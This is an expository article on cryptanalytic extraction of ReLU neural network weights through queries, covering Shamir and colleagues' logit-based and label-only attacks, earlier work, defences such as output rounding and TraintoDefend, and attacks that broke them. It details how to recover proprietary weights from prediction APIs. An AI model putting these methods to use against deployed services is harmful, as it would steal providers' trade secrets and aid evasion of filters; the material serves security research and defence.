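# Adi Shamir's neural network extraction attacks and the wider work on stealing models through queries

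## Model extraction and its link to code-breaking

Model extraction means recovering a machine-learning model, or a working copy of it, when one can only send it inputs and record the answers. The attacker usually wants the model's weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network (here including the constant terms called biases). Companies that sell access to a model over the internet tend to keep its weights secret. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov give two reasons for this in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020): the weights are a trade secret that took expensive data, tuning and computing to produce, and anyone who has them can more easily craft inputs that get past a spam or abuse filter, or extract private training data from the model.

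Adi Shamir, a cryptographer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, is the S in RSA, the encryption method he devised in 1977 with Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits him with differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers that he developed with Eli Biham. He wrote both of his extraction papers with collaborators, chiefly from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which describes him in *Building Resilient AI with CRC's DNN Breakthrough* as an adviser to its cryptography centre.

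*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), from the Eurocrypt 2024 conference, described an attack on a network whose exact numerical outputs the attacker can read. A year later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that needs only the predicted label.

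### A network made of flat pieces

Both papers deal with fully connected ReLU networks, the simplest kind of deep network. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photo. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and a bias, and applies the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first, and so on. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit becomes the label.

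The network alternates between a linear step (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) and a row of on/off switches. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that convolutional networks, common in image recognition, are a special case of this structure.

A tiny example shows what follows from this. Take two inputs, x and y, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output:

- A = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- B = ReLU(x − y)
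- output = 2A − B

Neuron A switches on the line x + y = 1 and neuron B on the line x = y. Those two lines cut the plane into four regions, and within each region the output is an ordinary linear formula:

| Region | Neurons that are on | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y < 1 and x < y | neither | 0 |
| x + y > 1 and x < y | A | 2x + 2y − 2 |
| x + y < 1 and x > y | B | −x + y |
| x + y > 1 and x > y | A and B | x + 3y − 2 |

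When the input crosses A's line, the coefficients of x and y change from (0, 0) to (2, 2) if B is off, and from (−1, 1) to (1, 3) if B is on. The change is (2, 2) in both cases, which is A's own weights, (1, 1), multiplied by the weight of 2 on A's output. Someone who could measure the network's slope on both sides of that line would therefore have A's weights up to a multiplying factor, without knowing anything else about the network. Every attack on ReLU networks in this literature relies on some version of this method, so the attacks do not extend to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no sharp bend to find.

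Real networks have far more regions, and the switching surface of a neuron in a deeper layer bends wherever it meets the surface of an earlier one. Inside any one region everything is still flat. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, write the local behaviour around an input **x** as

f(**x** + **δ**) = f(**x**) + F**δ**, where F = W_L · D_{L−1} · W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ · W₁.

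Here **δ** is a change to the input small enough that no neuron turns on or off, each W is a layer's weight matrix, and each D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros recording which neurons in that layer are on. The Ds therefore stay fixed, and the whole network, however deep, reduces to the single matrix F.

### Why cryptographers recognised the problem

A block cipher scrambles a fixed-length block of data under a secret key, in repeated rounds. Each round mixes the whole block with a linear step and passes small pieces of it through S-boxes, which are fixed non-linear lookup tables. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues compare this structure to a ReLU network. In both, the non-linear parts (S-boxes or ReLUs) are public, and the linear parts contain the secrets, which are round keys in the cipher and weights in the network. The attacker of either system chooses each new input based on the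 outputs seen so far.

An attacker who queries a model and chooses each new input based on earlier outputs is using what cryptographers call an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers expect any serious cipher to resist such attacks, but Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov pointed out that the field took decades to learn how to build ciphers that do. They argued that it would be deeply surprising if neural networks, which are not designed to resist these attacks, did so anyway. Their own attack borrows from differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker feeds a cipher pairs of inputs with a small chosen difference and studies how that difference changes through the cipher's rounds.

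The analogy between neural networks and block ciphers is a bit loose. In AES, the most widely used block cipher, the linear mixing is public and only the key material added in each round is secret, whereas a neural network's whole weight matrix is secret. The goals also differ, since a cryptographer can declare a cipher broken after only distinguishing its output from random noise, but an extraction attack must recover the weights.

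Local linearity is a much bigger difference, and it makes ReLU networks far easier targets than ciphers for the cryptanalyst's tools. Cipher designers work to destroy it by guaranteeing that changing even one input bit disturbs many S-boxes, so a small difference soon becomes unpredictable. In a ReLU network, a small enough change turns no ReLU on or off, and the output moves by exactly F**δ**. Ito and colleagues call this one of the key reasons extraction is feasible in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size, not exponentially).

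One difference between ciphers and neural networks makes extraction harder. In his talk slides, *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir describes cryptography as "essentially digital" and deep learning as "essentially analog". Ciphers handle bits, which are either right or wrong, while networks handle real numbers, which computers store with rounding errors. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report that many components of their attack would be much simpler with infinitely precise arithmetic.

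### How much the attacker sees

How hard extraction is depends heavily on what the model returns. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted the possibilities into five levels, which the label-only paper numbers S1 to S5:

| Level | What each query returns |
| --- | --- |
| S1 | the winning label only (the "hard-label" setting) |
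| S2 | the winning label and its probability score |
| S3 | the top k labels and their scores |
| S4 | all labels and their scores |
| S5 | all the logits |

Shamir's first attack works at S5 and his second at S1, where the attacker gets far less information. At S5, the attacker gets a high-precision number for every class and can compute slopes by comparing the outputs for nearby inputs. At S1, with two classes, each query yields a single bit, so a neuron can switch and change the slope without changing the label the attacker sees.

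S4 and S5 give an attacker nearly the same information. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into scores, and the logarithm of the ratio of two scores is the difference between their logits. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their attack can use either scores or logits. Returning full-precision probabilities instead of logits therefore gives a provider little extra protection.

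### Recovering weights and copying behaviour

People use "stealing a model" for quite different achievements. Jagielski and colleagues separate them by how closely the copy must match.

The strictest standard for a copy, identical weights, is impossible to meet for a ReLU network if the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In the tiny network, swapping neurons A and B, along with the weights on their outputs, changes nothing observable. Multiplying A's weights and bias by 10, so that it computes ReLU(10x + 10y − 10), and cutting its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.2 also leaves the output the same for every input. The attacker therefore can't distinguish these versions from the original with any number of queries. Canales-Martínez and colleagues add a couple of other cases, such as merging two identical neurons or deleting one whose output the next layer doesn't use.

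Multiplying by a *negative* number can't be undone by adjusting the outgoing weight. ReLU(−x − y + 1) switches between on and off along the same line as A, but it is on where A is off. So an attacker who has found A's line knows A's weights up to a factor, and can choose any size for that factor but must get its sign right. Much of the work in the two Shamir papers goes into recovering these signs.

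The best an attacker can hope for is a *functionally equivalent* copy, which gives the same output as the original on every input. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov allow for rounding error by calling two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for an x drawn from that set.

Jagielski and colleagues place *fidelity* below this. Its goal is a copy that agrees with the original on some realistic range of inputs, including those the original gets wrong. The easiest goal is *task accuracy*, where the copy only has to perform the task well. Attackers usually pursue both through distillation, in which they collect the original's answers and train a new model on them.

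Distillation can require very few queries. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues used only 250 queries, along with the original's unlabelled training images, to train a copy with 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. But their experiments also show a limit on how closely a copy can match the original. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, they trained copies repeatedly from the same labelled data and changed only the randomness of training. Agreement was 93.4% on test images and 60.2% on random noise. Even with all the random seeds fixed, so that only tiny variations in the graphics hardware remained, it reached only 93.7% and 65.7%. These figures come from one small dataset and the training methods of 2019, but I would expect the gap between ordinary images and noise to be typical, since the training data contain almost no information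 about how the original treats noise.

Direct recovery of weights avoids that limit, but it can't work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a 1/pᵏ fraction of inputs, where p is the number of values each input can take and k grows with the network's width. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so for k = 10 the attacker would need on the order of 2⁸⁰ queries to find a nonzero output. Claims of efficient extraction therefore apply to networks that people actually train, and they depend on further assumptions.

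### The problem before 2020

The question first arose in work on learning rather than theft. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, first published in 1988, Blum and Rivest considered a network of two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs which side of a threshold its input falls on. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of inputs and correct outputs is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. At face value, this seems to rule out practical extraction.

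A learner can get around the difficulty of Blum and Rivest's problem by choosing the inputs itself. In their problem, someone else supplies the examples, which may be the least helpful ones possible. Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, let the learner ask for the label of any point, and proved that networks with one hidden layer of up to four threshold units can then be learned in polynomial time.

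In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang describe how to recover a network's hidden units by querying its labels. Their method starts with one example labelled positive and one labelled negative. A hidden unit must switch somewhere on the straight line between them. The method queries the label at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats, so each query halves the uncertainty about where the switch occurs. Once it has found as many points on one unit's switching plane as the network has inputs, it can calculate that unit's weights by solving a system of linear equations. In tests on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the method found at least 197 of the 200 planes in each of five trials. It isn't guaranteed to work at that size, because several planes can pass between the same pair of examples and the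 search may never find some of them.

Baum's method is recognisably a label-only attack, three decades before the modern ones, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues trace the hard-label setting back to him. His task was easier, though, because his networks used threshold units, so a label could change only where a hidden unit switched. In a ReLU network, a label can also change inside a linear region, where no neuron switches between active and inactive.

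Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, asked whether a network's outputs determine its weights, and proved that they do for networks with the smooth activation function tanh. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the argument, which extends the network's input to complex numbers and recovers the layers and weights from the points near which the output grows without limit. The theorem needs some mild conditions (no weight may be zero, for instance), and it determines the network only up to reordering the neurons within a layer and flipping the sign of every weight attached to a neuron. For tanh, then, the sign can be flipped without changing the output but the scale is fixed, the reverse of the ReLU case. The theorem doesn't provide a practical attack, since it assumes perfect knowledge of infinitely many outputs.

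Security researchers took up the problem later, through work on spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how a spammer could copy a filter, using only its verdicts, in order to find a message that it lets through. Their filter was linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The attacker starts from a blocked message and changes its features one by one towards those of a harmless message. The change that flips the verdict reveals a feature with a non-zero weight and the sign of that weight. The attacker then adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly on the threshold, and moves it one unit further so that the message is a known distance from the threshold. How far each of the other features must then move to flip the verdict gives its weight relative to the first. If the features can vary continuously, the attacker can find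 every weight to any desired accuracy with a polynomial number of queries.

Commercial services gave the problem its modern form. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values with their labels. For logistic regression, a simple and popular classifier, that gives the game away. The confidence is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), so ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, and each query hands over one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. With d input features, d + 1 queries are generally enough. On Amazon's service they extracted a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on all the inputs they tested. (The victims were models they had trained in their own accounts.)

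They also tested their attacks against the obvious defence of returning only labels, without scores. The attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model they still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of the input space.

None of this recovered the weights of a deep ReLU network. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues introduced what they describe as the first practical attack to recover a network's weights directly from ordinary queries, though it handles only a single hidden layer. The attack reads 64-bit logits along a straight line through the input space, finds the points where the slope jumps, and works out each neuron from its jump, much as in the tiny network above. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to deeper networks in 2020, and Shamir's first paper builds on their attack.

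## Shamir's first attack, which reads exact numerical outputs

Shamir's first attack speeds up one step of the method that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented at the Crypto conference in 2020. That method recovers a network layer by layer. In each layer, the attacker finds every neuron's signature, which is its weights up to an unknown multiplying factor, and then works out whether that factor is positive or negative. Shamir and his co-authors reduced the time needed to find these signs from exponential to polynomial, but did not change the search for signatures.

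### Signatures from jumps in slope

The attacker picks a random straight line through the input space and measures the network's output along it. The output is a series of straight pieces, and each bend between them marks a critical point, an input at which one neuron's ReLU switches between off and on. To locate a bend, Carlini and colleagues measure the output and its slope at both ends of a stretch of the line, extend the two straight pieces until they cross, and query the network at the crossing. If the output matches the predicted value, the stretch almost certainly contains a single bend, located at the crossing. Otherwise they cut the stretch in half and try again.

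Suppose that near the input (1, 1) a network computes

f = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + other neurons,

where the other neurons have a combined slope of (1, 4) and none of them switches nearby. At (1, 1) the expression inside the ReLU is zero, so this is a critical point. On the side where the neuron is on, it adds 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3) to the slope, for a total of (7, 1). On the other side the slope is just (1, 4). The attacker measures both slopes and subtracts. The other neurons cancel out, and the difference of (6, −3) gives the ratio of the neuron's two weights, −3/6 = −1/2. The bias follows from the position of the bend: with weights (1, −1/2), the expression is zero at (1, 1) only if the bias is −1/2.

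An attacker cannot tell from a single bend which layer its neuron is in. But a first-layer neuron gives the same signature at all of its critical points, while a deeper neuron generally gives a different one each time, because the attacker's equations are wrong for deeper layers. Carlini and colleagues therefore collect many critical points and keep the signatures that recur. Once they have the first layer, including the signs, they can calculate its outputs for any input. They then "peel off" that layer and attack the remaining network, which has one layer fewer.

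In deeper layers, the attacker can no longer change a layer's inputs one at a time. Instead, it makes small random changes to the network's input, calculates how each one changes the previous layer's outputs, and solves a system of linear equations for the weights. On average, half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given input. They output zero, so the weights applied to their outputs have no effect, and the attacker gets only a partial signature. Carlini and colleagues merge partial signatures if the entries they share are proportional. For example, (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and (1, 2, ?, ?, 5) combine into (1, 2, ?, 3, 5). To fill the remaining gap, the attacker follows the neuron's switching surface into regions where other neurons are on.

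### Why the sign stays hidden

In the example, the attacker knows that the slope jumps by (6, −3), but not on which side of the bend the neuron is on. Write z for 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. For every z,

3·ReLU(z) = 3·ReLU(−z) + 3z.

The extra term 3z is linear, so the other neurons could supply it. A network with the reversed neuron, ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), and other neurons with a combined slope of (7, 1) would give exactly the same outputs around (1, 1), so measuring this one bend can't distinguish the two networks.

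Carlini and colleagues could find signs with little computation when they had full control over a layer's inputs. They moved one neuron's value up and down while holding the others still, and saw which direction changed the output. This works only if the network narrows sharply from layer to layer. For other networks, they tried every combination of signs in the layer. To test a guess, they took many critical points of one neuron in the next layer, calculated the current layer's outputs under the guessed signs, and checked whether any single set of weights could put that neuron at its switching point for all of them.

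This search needs few extra queries, but each additional neuron doubles the computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷, too many for any computer to try. Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, but their largest target with more than one hidden layer had 4,020 parameters.

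### Three ways to find the signs

The attacker can usually find the sign by stepping away from the bend in opposite directions and comparing how much the output changes. From (1, 1), the attacker moves by (2, −1)ε, where ε is tiny. This direction changes the target neuron the most. With a slope of (7, 1), the output changes by 14ε − ε = 13ε. An equal step in the opposite direction changes it by only 2ε. The larger change suggests that the neuron is on in the forward direction. This is correct, because the neuron contributed 15ε there and the other neurons contributed −2ε.

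This inference assumes that the target neuron outweighs all the others combined, and it can be wrong. If the other neurons had a slope of (−4, 2), the output would change by 5ε on the side where the target neuron is on and by 10ε on the side where it is off, and the attacker would choose the wrong sign. The attacker chooses wrongly whenever the other neurons push the output in the opposite direction with more than half of the target's strength.

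Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this method the neuron wiggle. Because a single test can give the wrong sign, they repeat it at 200 critical points of the same neuron and take the majority answer. Different neurons in the later layers are active at each point, which changes how strongly and in which direction each neuron affects the output. A test that gives the wrong sign at one point will therefore often give the right sign at another. They use the share of votes for the majority sign as a confidence level.

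The wiggle works best in wide layers. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so a step aligned with one neuron's weights hardly changes the other neurons' values. In a narrow layer, several neurons may change together. The method also works less well when a layer has far more neurons than independent directions in which the attacker can still change its inputs. Voting doesn't help in the last hidden layer, because each neuron there affects the output through the same fixed weights at every input. If a neuron's output weight is small, other neurons can outweigh its effect at every critical point.

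For that layer they turn the fixed output weights to the attacker's advantage. The size of a neuron's bend gives its output weight cₖ, whatever its sign. The attacker can also calculate the neuron's value eₖ before the ReLU, except for its sign, so the neuron must be sending either ReLU(eₖ) or ReLU(−eₖ) to the output. Hence

f(x) = Σ cₖ · [sₖ·ReLU(eₖ) + (1 − sₖ)·ReLU(−eₖ)] + b,

where sₖ is 1 if the assumed sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. The only unknowns are the sₖ and the bias b. Each random input gives one linear equation, and the attacker needs just one more equation than there are neurons. In earlier layers this breaks down, since the cₖ change from one input to the next.

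The first layers allow a simpler method, which the paper calls SOE, for "system of equations". The attacker makes small changes to one input, calculates how each change moves the neurons of the target layer, and records the change in the output. With enough changes, the attacker can solve for all the neurons' effects on the output together. A neuron that is off has an effect of exactly zero. If such a neuron should be on according to its recovered weights, the attacker flips their sign.

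SOE needs as many independent directions of movement as the target layer has neurons. Every neuron that is off in an earlier layer can remove a direction, and later layers can't restore it. In the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested, which had 256 neurons per layer, random inputs left on average 127 directions after the first layer, 80 after the second and about 68 from the fourth layer on. SOE still works on the second layer because the attacker can look for an input that turns on every neuron in the first. In deeper layers, it usually fails unless each layer is about half as wide as the one before.

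### The test on an image classifier

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried these methods on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 parameters. Its accuracy was 52%, about normal for a plain fully connected network on this task, though the best image models of the time reached 99.5%.

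They used SOE on layers 1 and 2, the wiggle on layers 3 to 7 and the last-layer method on layer 8. The headline figure of 32 minutes to find all the signs on a 256-core computer is a projection. The wiggle took about four minutes per neuron, and the neurons of a layer can run in parallel, so eight layers would take 32 minutes. The wiggle got the signs of three of the 256 neurons in layer 7 wrong. All three had low confidence, and according to the paper, testing more critical points could fix them.

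More importantly, the experiment recovered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues openly assumed that the attacker already had the correct signature of every neuron. The paper's claim to extract all the parameters of a deep network in polynomial time therefore depends on the 2020 signature method working on deep networks, and Carlini and colleagues had never run it on more than three hidden layers.

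### Running the whole attack

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, combined signature recovery and sign recovery in one program. They confirmed that, with the wiggle, finding signs was no longer the bottleneck. It took as little as 0.002% of the total time in their larger models. Recovering signatures was now the hard part. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, they stopped the attack on layer 4 after 36 hours with 6 of the 16 neurons recovered. After the same time on layer 8, they had recovered none, even though these layers were much smaller than the 256-neuron layers in Shamir's test.

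The attack's speed and accuracy also varied widely with the random seed. On the second layer of a smaller MNIST network, one seed gave a fully correct result in 54 seconds. Three others took over 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 neurons wrong.

Foerster and colleagues also found that extra critical points don't help recover the difficult signs. Confidence settled after about ten votes, and for many models the number of correct signs stopped rising by 25. Some neurons have weights so close to their neighbours' that no wiggle can isolate them, and when the researchers moved such a neuron even closer to its neighbours, the vote returned the wrong sign with high confidence. A single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer, so they tried every combination of signs for the low-confidence neurons to see which one let the next layer's extraction succeed. This search is still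 exponential, like the older one, but it stayed manageable because they never found more than ten such neurons.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, explained why signature recovery stalled after the third layer. One cause is that some critical points give too little information to determine a neuron's weights. Suppose three neurons in layer 2 are on at a critical point, but only two are on in layer 1. Everything after layer 1 can then move in at most two independent directions, which isn't enough to determine three weights. The old program still returned an answer, but it was wrong. In layer 4 of one small MNIST network, only about 6% of the critical points determined the weights uniquely. Liu and colleagues instead kept all the weights that fit each critical point and looked for the overlap between the sets from two points, which let them use at least 90% of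 the points.

The other cause is phantom neurons, which look convincing but don't belong to the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues proved that two critical points of the same deeper neuron give matching signatures whenever the same neurons are on in the layers between. Carlini and colleagues had thought such accidental matches very unlikely. To remove phantoms, Liu and colleagues check where each candidate's switching surface bends. The surface of a neuron in the target layer can bend only where an earlier, already recovered neuron switches, so a candidate with any other bend must belong to a deeper layer. This test misses some phantoms, so they also use other filters, such as discarding candidates that few critical points support.

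To find the signs, they combined SOE with the wiggle, using the wiggle's most confident results to remove unknowns from the equations until the rest could be solved. They reran the sign test on Shamir's CIFAR-10 network, again assuming that all earlier weights were correct. Using at most a million critical points, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got none wrong.

They then ran the complete attack, with no recovered values supplied in advance, on three much smaller networks:

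| Network | Time | Queries | Weights recovered | Inputs covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers of 8 neurons | 19.5 hours | about 930 million | 99.90% | 73% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 8 neurons | 1.8 hours | about 300 million | 99.68% | 75% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 16 neurons | stopped in layer 7 | – | – | – |

The last column, "Inputs covered", is more informative than the percentage of weights in the column before it. It gives the share of inputs for which the copy doesn't rely on any weight that the attack missed. The percentage of weights looks better mainly because most weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the smaller MNIST network, that layer has 6,272 of the 6,728 weights. Liu and colleagues measured coverage on random points in a large box, so the figure for real images could be higher or lower.

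More queries won't recover some of the missing weights. The attacker can measure the weight between two neurons only at a critical point of the later neuron where the earlier one is on. In some networks no such point exists, even though other inputs turn both neurons on. One weight of this kind affected 11% of the input space in the MNIST network.

An end-to-end attack now works on networks with eight hidden layers, but those layers have only eight neurons each. Phantom neurons become rare in wide networks. In layer 4 of a network with 256 neurons per layer, only 3 of 189 candidates were false. The obstacle in wide networks becomes the computation needed to compare critical points. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main limit on the complete attack.

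### How many digits the attacker needs

All of these attacks assume that the network calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and returns every digit. They need this precision because they estimate slopes from tiny differences between outputs. Foerster and colleagues report that a correct wiggle typically changes the output by around 10⁻⁹.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, the error was about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights and 10⁻⁴ in the second's, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer's weights before attacking the next layer. They use the rough weights to predict more critical points, locate the true ones nearby, and solve for the weights again, which reduces the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

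An obvious defence is to round the outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Noman and colleagues, who found that rounding disrupts the original attack but that an attacker can adapt by measuring slopes over longer distances. If outputs are rounded to four decimals, the difference between two of them can be off by up to 0.0001. This makes the slope wrong by up to 0.01 over a step of 0.01, but only by about 0.0003 over a step of 0.3. In a ReLU network, the longer step adds no error until it crosses a point where another neuron switches on or off, so rounding disrupts the attack most where the flat regions are small.

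*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a related experiment on a network with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. Rounding to four decimals cut the score for recovering weight directions to 0.33 at the attack's usual step of 0.01, but a step of 0.3 brought it back to 0.92. The experiment covered only one network and one level of rounding, so coarser rounding might still work, though it would remove digits that some honest users need. Shamir's second attack showed that even returning only the label, the coarsest form of rounding, doesn't rule out extraction.

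Attackers can also get more information from each imprecise answer. A classifier with ten classes returns ten numbers, and when one neuron switches, the slopes of all ten jump in proportion to that neuron's weights. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) combine these jumps into a single estimate of the signature without extra queries. Their estimates are more accurate than those from a single output, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic. They also tested 16-bit arithmetic, which is closer to how many deployed models run. This improves one step of the attack but isn't a full extraction at low precision.

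### Training a network to resist

A provider could instead train the network so that its neurons are hard to tell apart. Kurian and Aysu proposed this defence, called TraintoDefend, in 2025, and Wu and colleagues call it the first designed specifically against this kind of attack. During training, it adds a penalty for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons. This is meant to make similar neurons switch together, so that a jump in slope combines both and the attacker can't isolate either one. The defence adds no overhead when the network is in use, and protecting the first layer should be enough, since the attack must extract that layer before the second. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract their protected networks within 48 hours.

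Wu and colleagues then broke the defence. They pointed out that neurons with similar weights can switch at different places. ReLU(x + y − 1) and ReLU(x + y − 1.1), for instance, have identical weights but switch on two parallel lines, and a small enough step crosses only one of them. The signatures could therefore still be measured. The attack had failed because it treated two measurements as the same neuron if enough of their entries agreed, which lumped similar neurons together. Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the shared weights and the bias together. On six small protected networks trained on MNIST, recovery of the first layer's signatures rose from 0% to 100%.

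They tested only the protected layer's signatures, so an attacker would still face the usual difficulties with depth and rounding errors afterwards. Their attacker could also send unlimited queries and read unaltered outputs. A provider could combine a defence like this one with query limits, monitoring or added noise, none of which they tested.

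## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A provider can also withhold the numbers and return only the winning class. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Asiacrypt 2024) that, until then, researchers who had extracted ReLU networks from their logits described this as a defence. The earlier attacks find critical points by measuring slopes, which an attacker can't do with labels alone. The attacker can only see where the label changes, which usually isn't where a neuron switches.

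The tiny network with neurons A = ReLU(x + y − 1) and B = ReLU(x − y) and output 2A − B shows what an attacker can still learn from labels alone. Suppose it returns "low" for outputs below 1, "middle" from 1 to 3 and "high" above 3. Where x < y, the boundary between low and middle is the line x + y = 1.5. Where x > y, neuron B is also on, and the boundary becomes x + 3y = 3. The two pieces meet at (0.75, 0.75), on the line x = y where B switches on or off. So the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, bends where a neuron switches.

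An attacker with logits would subtract the slopes on the two sides, (2, 2) and (1, 3), to get B's weights up to a factor. Labels give only the directions of these slopes, so the attacker knows that one is a multiple of (1, 1) and the other a multiple of (1, 3), but can't subtract them without knowing their lengths.

Chen, Dong and colleagues avoided the subtraction by looking for points on the boundary where only one neuron in a layer is on. In the first layer, the slope at such a point is proportional to that neuron's weights. For a deeper neuron, every neuron in the layer before must also be on. The attack needs n + 1 suitable points to extract a network with n neurons, but the labels don't show which neurons are on at each point. It therefore tries every way of choosing n + 1 points from its collection, builds a candidate network from each choice, and discards those that don't fit.

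If those n neurons are spread over k hidden layers, the attack's computation grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k). With one hidden layer, that is 2²³ steps for four neurons and 2⁷⁶ for eight. The experiments used at most four neurons and covered only two-class classifiers. The largest network had 100,489 parameters, but only because each of its four neurons had 25,120 inputs. Shamir's second paper describes the attack as using a polynomial number of queries, but in the complexity analysis by Chen, Dong and colleagues, the number of queries doubles with each extra neuron.

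### Following the boundary to its bends

In that second paper, Carlini, Shamir and colleagues used the bends in the decision boundary. The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels and, as in Baum and Lang's method, repeatedly halves the segment between them to find a point on the boundary. The attacker then steps away in a random direction and searches for a second boundary point. The line through the two points runs along a flat piece of the boundary, and the attacker follows it until the boundary bends away. The bend is a dual point, an input that lies on the decision boundary and is also a critical point of some neuron.

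The attacker next measures the tilt of the flat piece on each side of the bend. From a point on the boundary, it moves a small distance α along one input coordinate, then searches along another for the distance β that leads back to the boundary. The ratio β/α determines the ratio between two entries of the vector perpendicular to the piece. Repeating this for each remaining coordinate gives the whole vector except for its length.

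With three inputs, the two pieces meet along a straight crease, like the halves of a folded card. The neuron's switching plane contains this crease but could be at any angle around it. A second crease from the same neuron fixes the plane, and the direction perpendicular to the plane is the neuron's signature. In the tiny network, with two inputs, the crease is a point. The boundary between middle and high bends at (1.25, 1.25), and the line through that point and (0.75, 0.75) is B's line, x = y.

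To combine creases, the attacker must work out which ones belong to the same neuron. Two random lines in space almost never lie in a common plane, so two creases that do almost certainly come from one neuron. In deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers it has already recovered to map each dual point to the input of the target layer, where the neuron's switching surface is flat again. A dual point gives no information about the weights from previous-layer neurons that are off at that point, so the attacker needs several dual points per neuron, and far more if an earlier neuron rarely turns on.

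### Signs from the distance to the next bend

The neuron wiggle doesn't work without numerical outputs, so Carlini and colleagues measured a distance instead. From a dual point, the attacker walks along the flat piece of the boundary on each side until a neuron in a later layer switches and bends the boundary again. On the side where the target neuron is on, it passes its changes to the later layers, so their values change faster and tend to reach a switch sooner. The flat pieces on that side are therefore usually shorter.

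A small step that changes the target neuron by ε changes each of the other neurons in a layer of width d by about ε/√d. When the target is on, the combined change has size √(ε² + d · ε²/d) = √2 · ε. When the target is off, it contributes nothing, so the combined change is about ε. By this rough calculation, later neurons should move about 1.4 times as fast when the target is on. The measured ratio was about 1.2.

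As with the wiggle, the attacker takes a majority vote over many points. If each vote is right 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 votes for 99% confidence in the sign. At 65%, about 100 are enough. Bends caused by neurons in earlier layers don't help determine the sign, but the attacker already knows those neurons and can leave their bends out. The last hidden layer has no neurons after it, so there the attacker measures the distance to another decision boundary instead.

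### What the CIFAR-10 test left out

The test network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 52% accuracy. It had 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons, in three layers of 256 and one of 64. Carlini and colleagues report that recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and they estimate about 8.5 hours for the signs. The recovered weights were usually accurate to 18 bits or more. All the signs were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second run with fresh points.

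These results do not come from an attack that used only labels. Carlini and colleagues' program calculated the tilt of the boundary from the network's own weights, and they timed sign recovery on the assumption that the attacker already had the dual points and the tilts. They also left out the time needed to sort dual points by neuron, which they said would take weeks if done naively. For each layer, they assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They left a complete attack from labels alone to future work.

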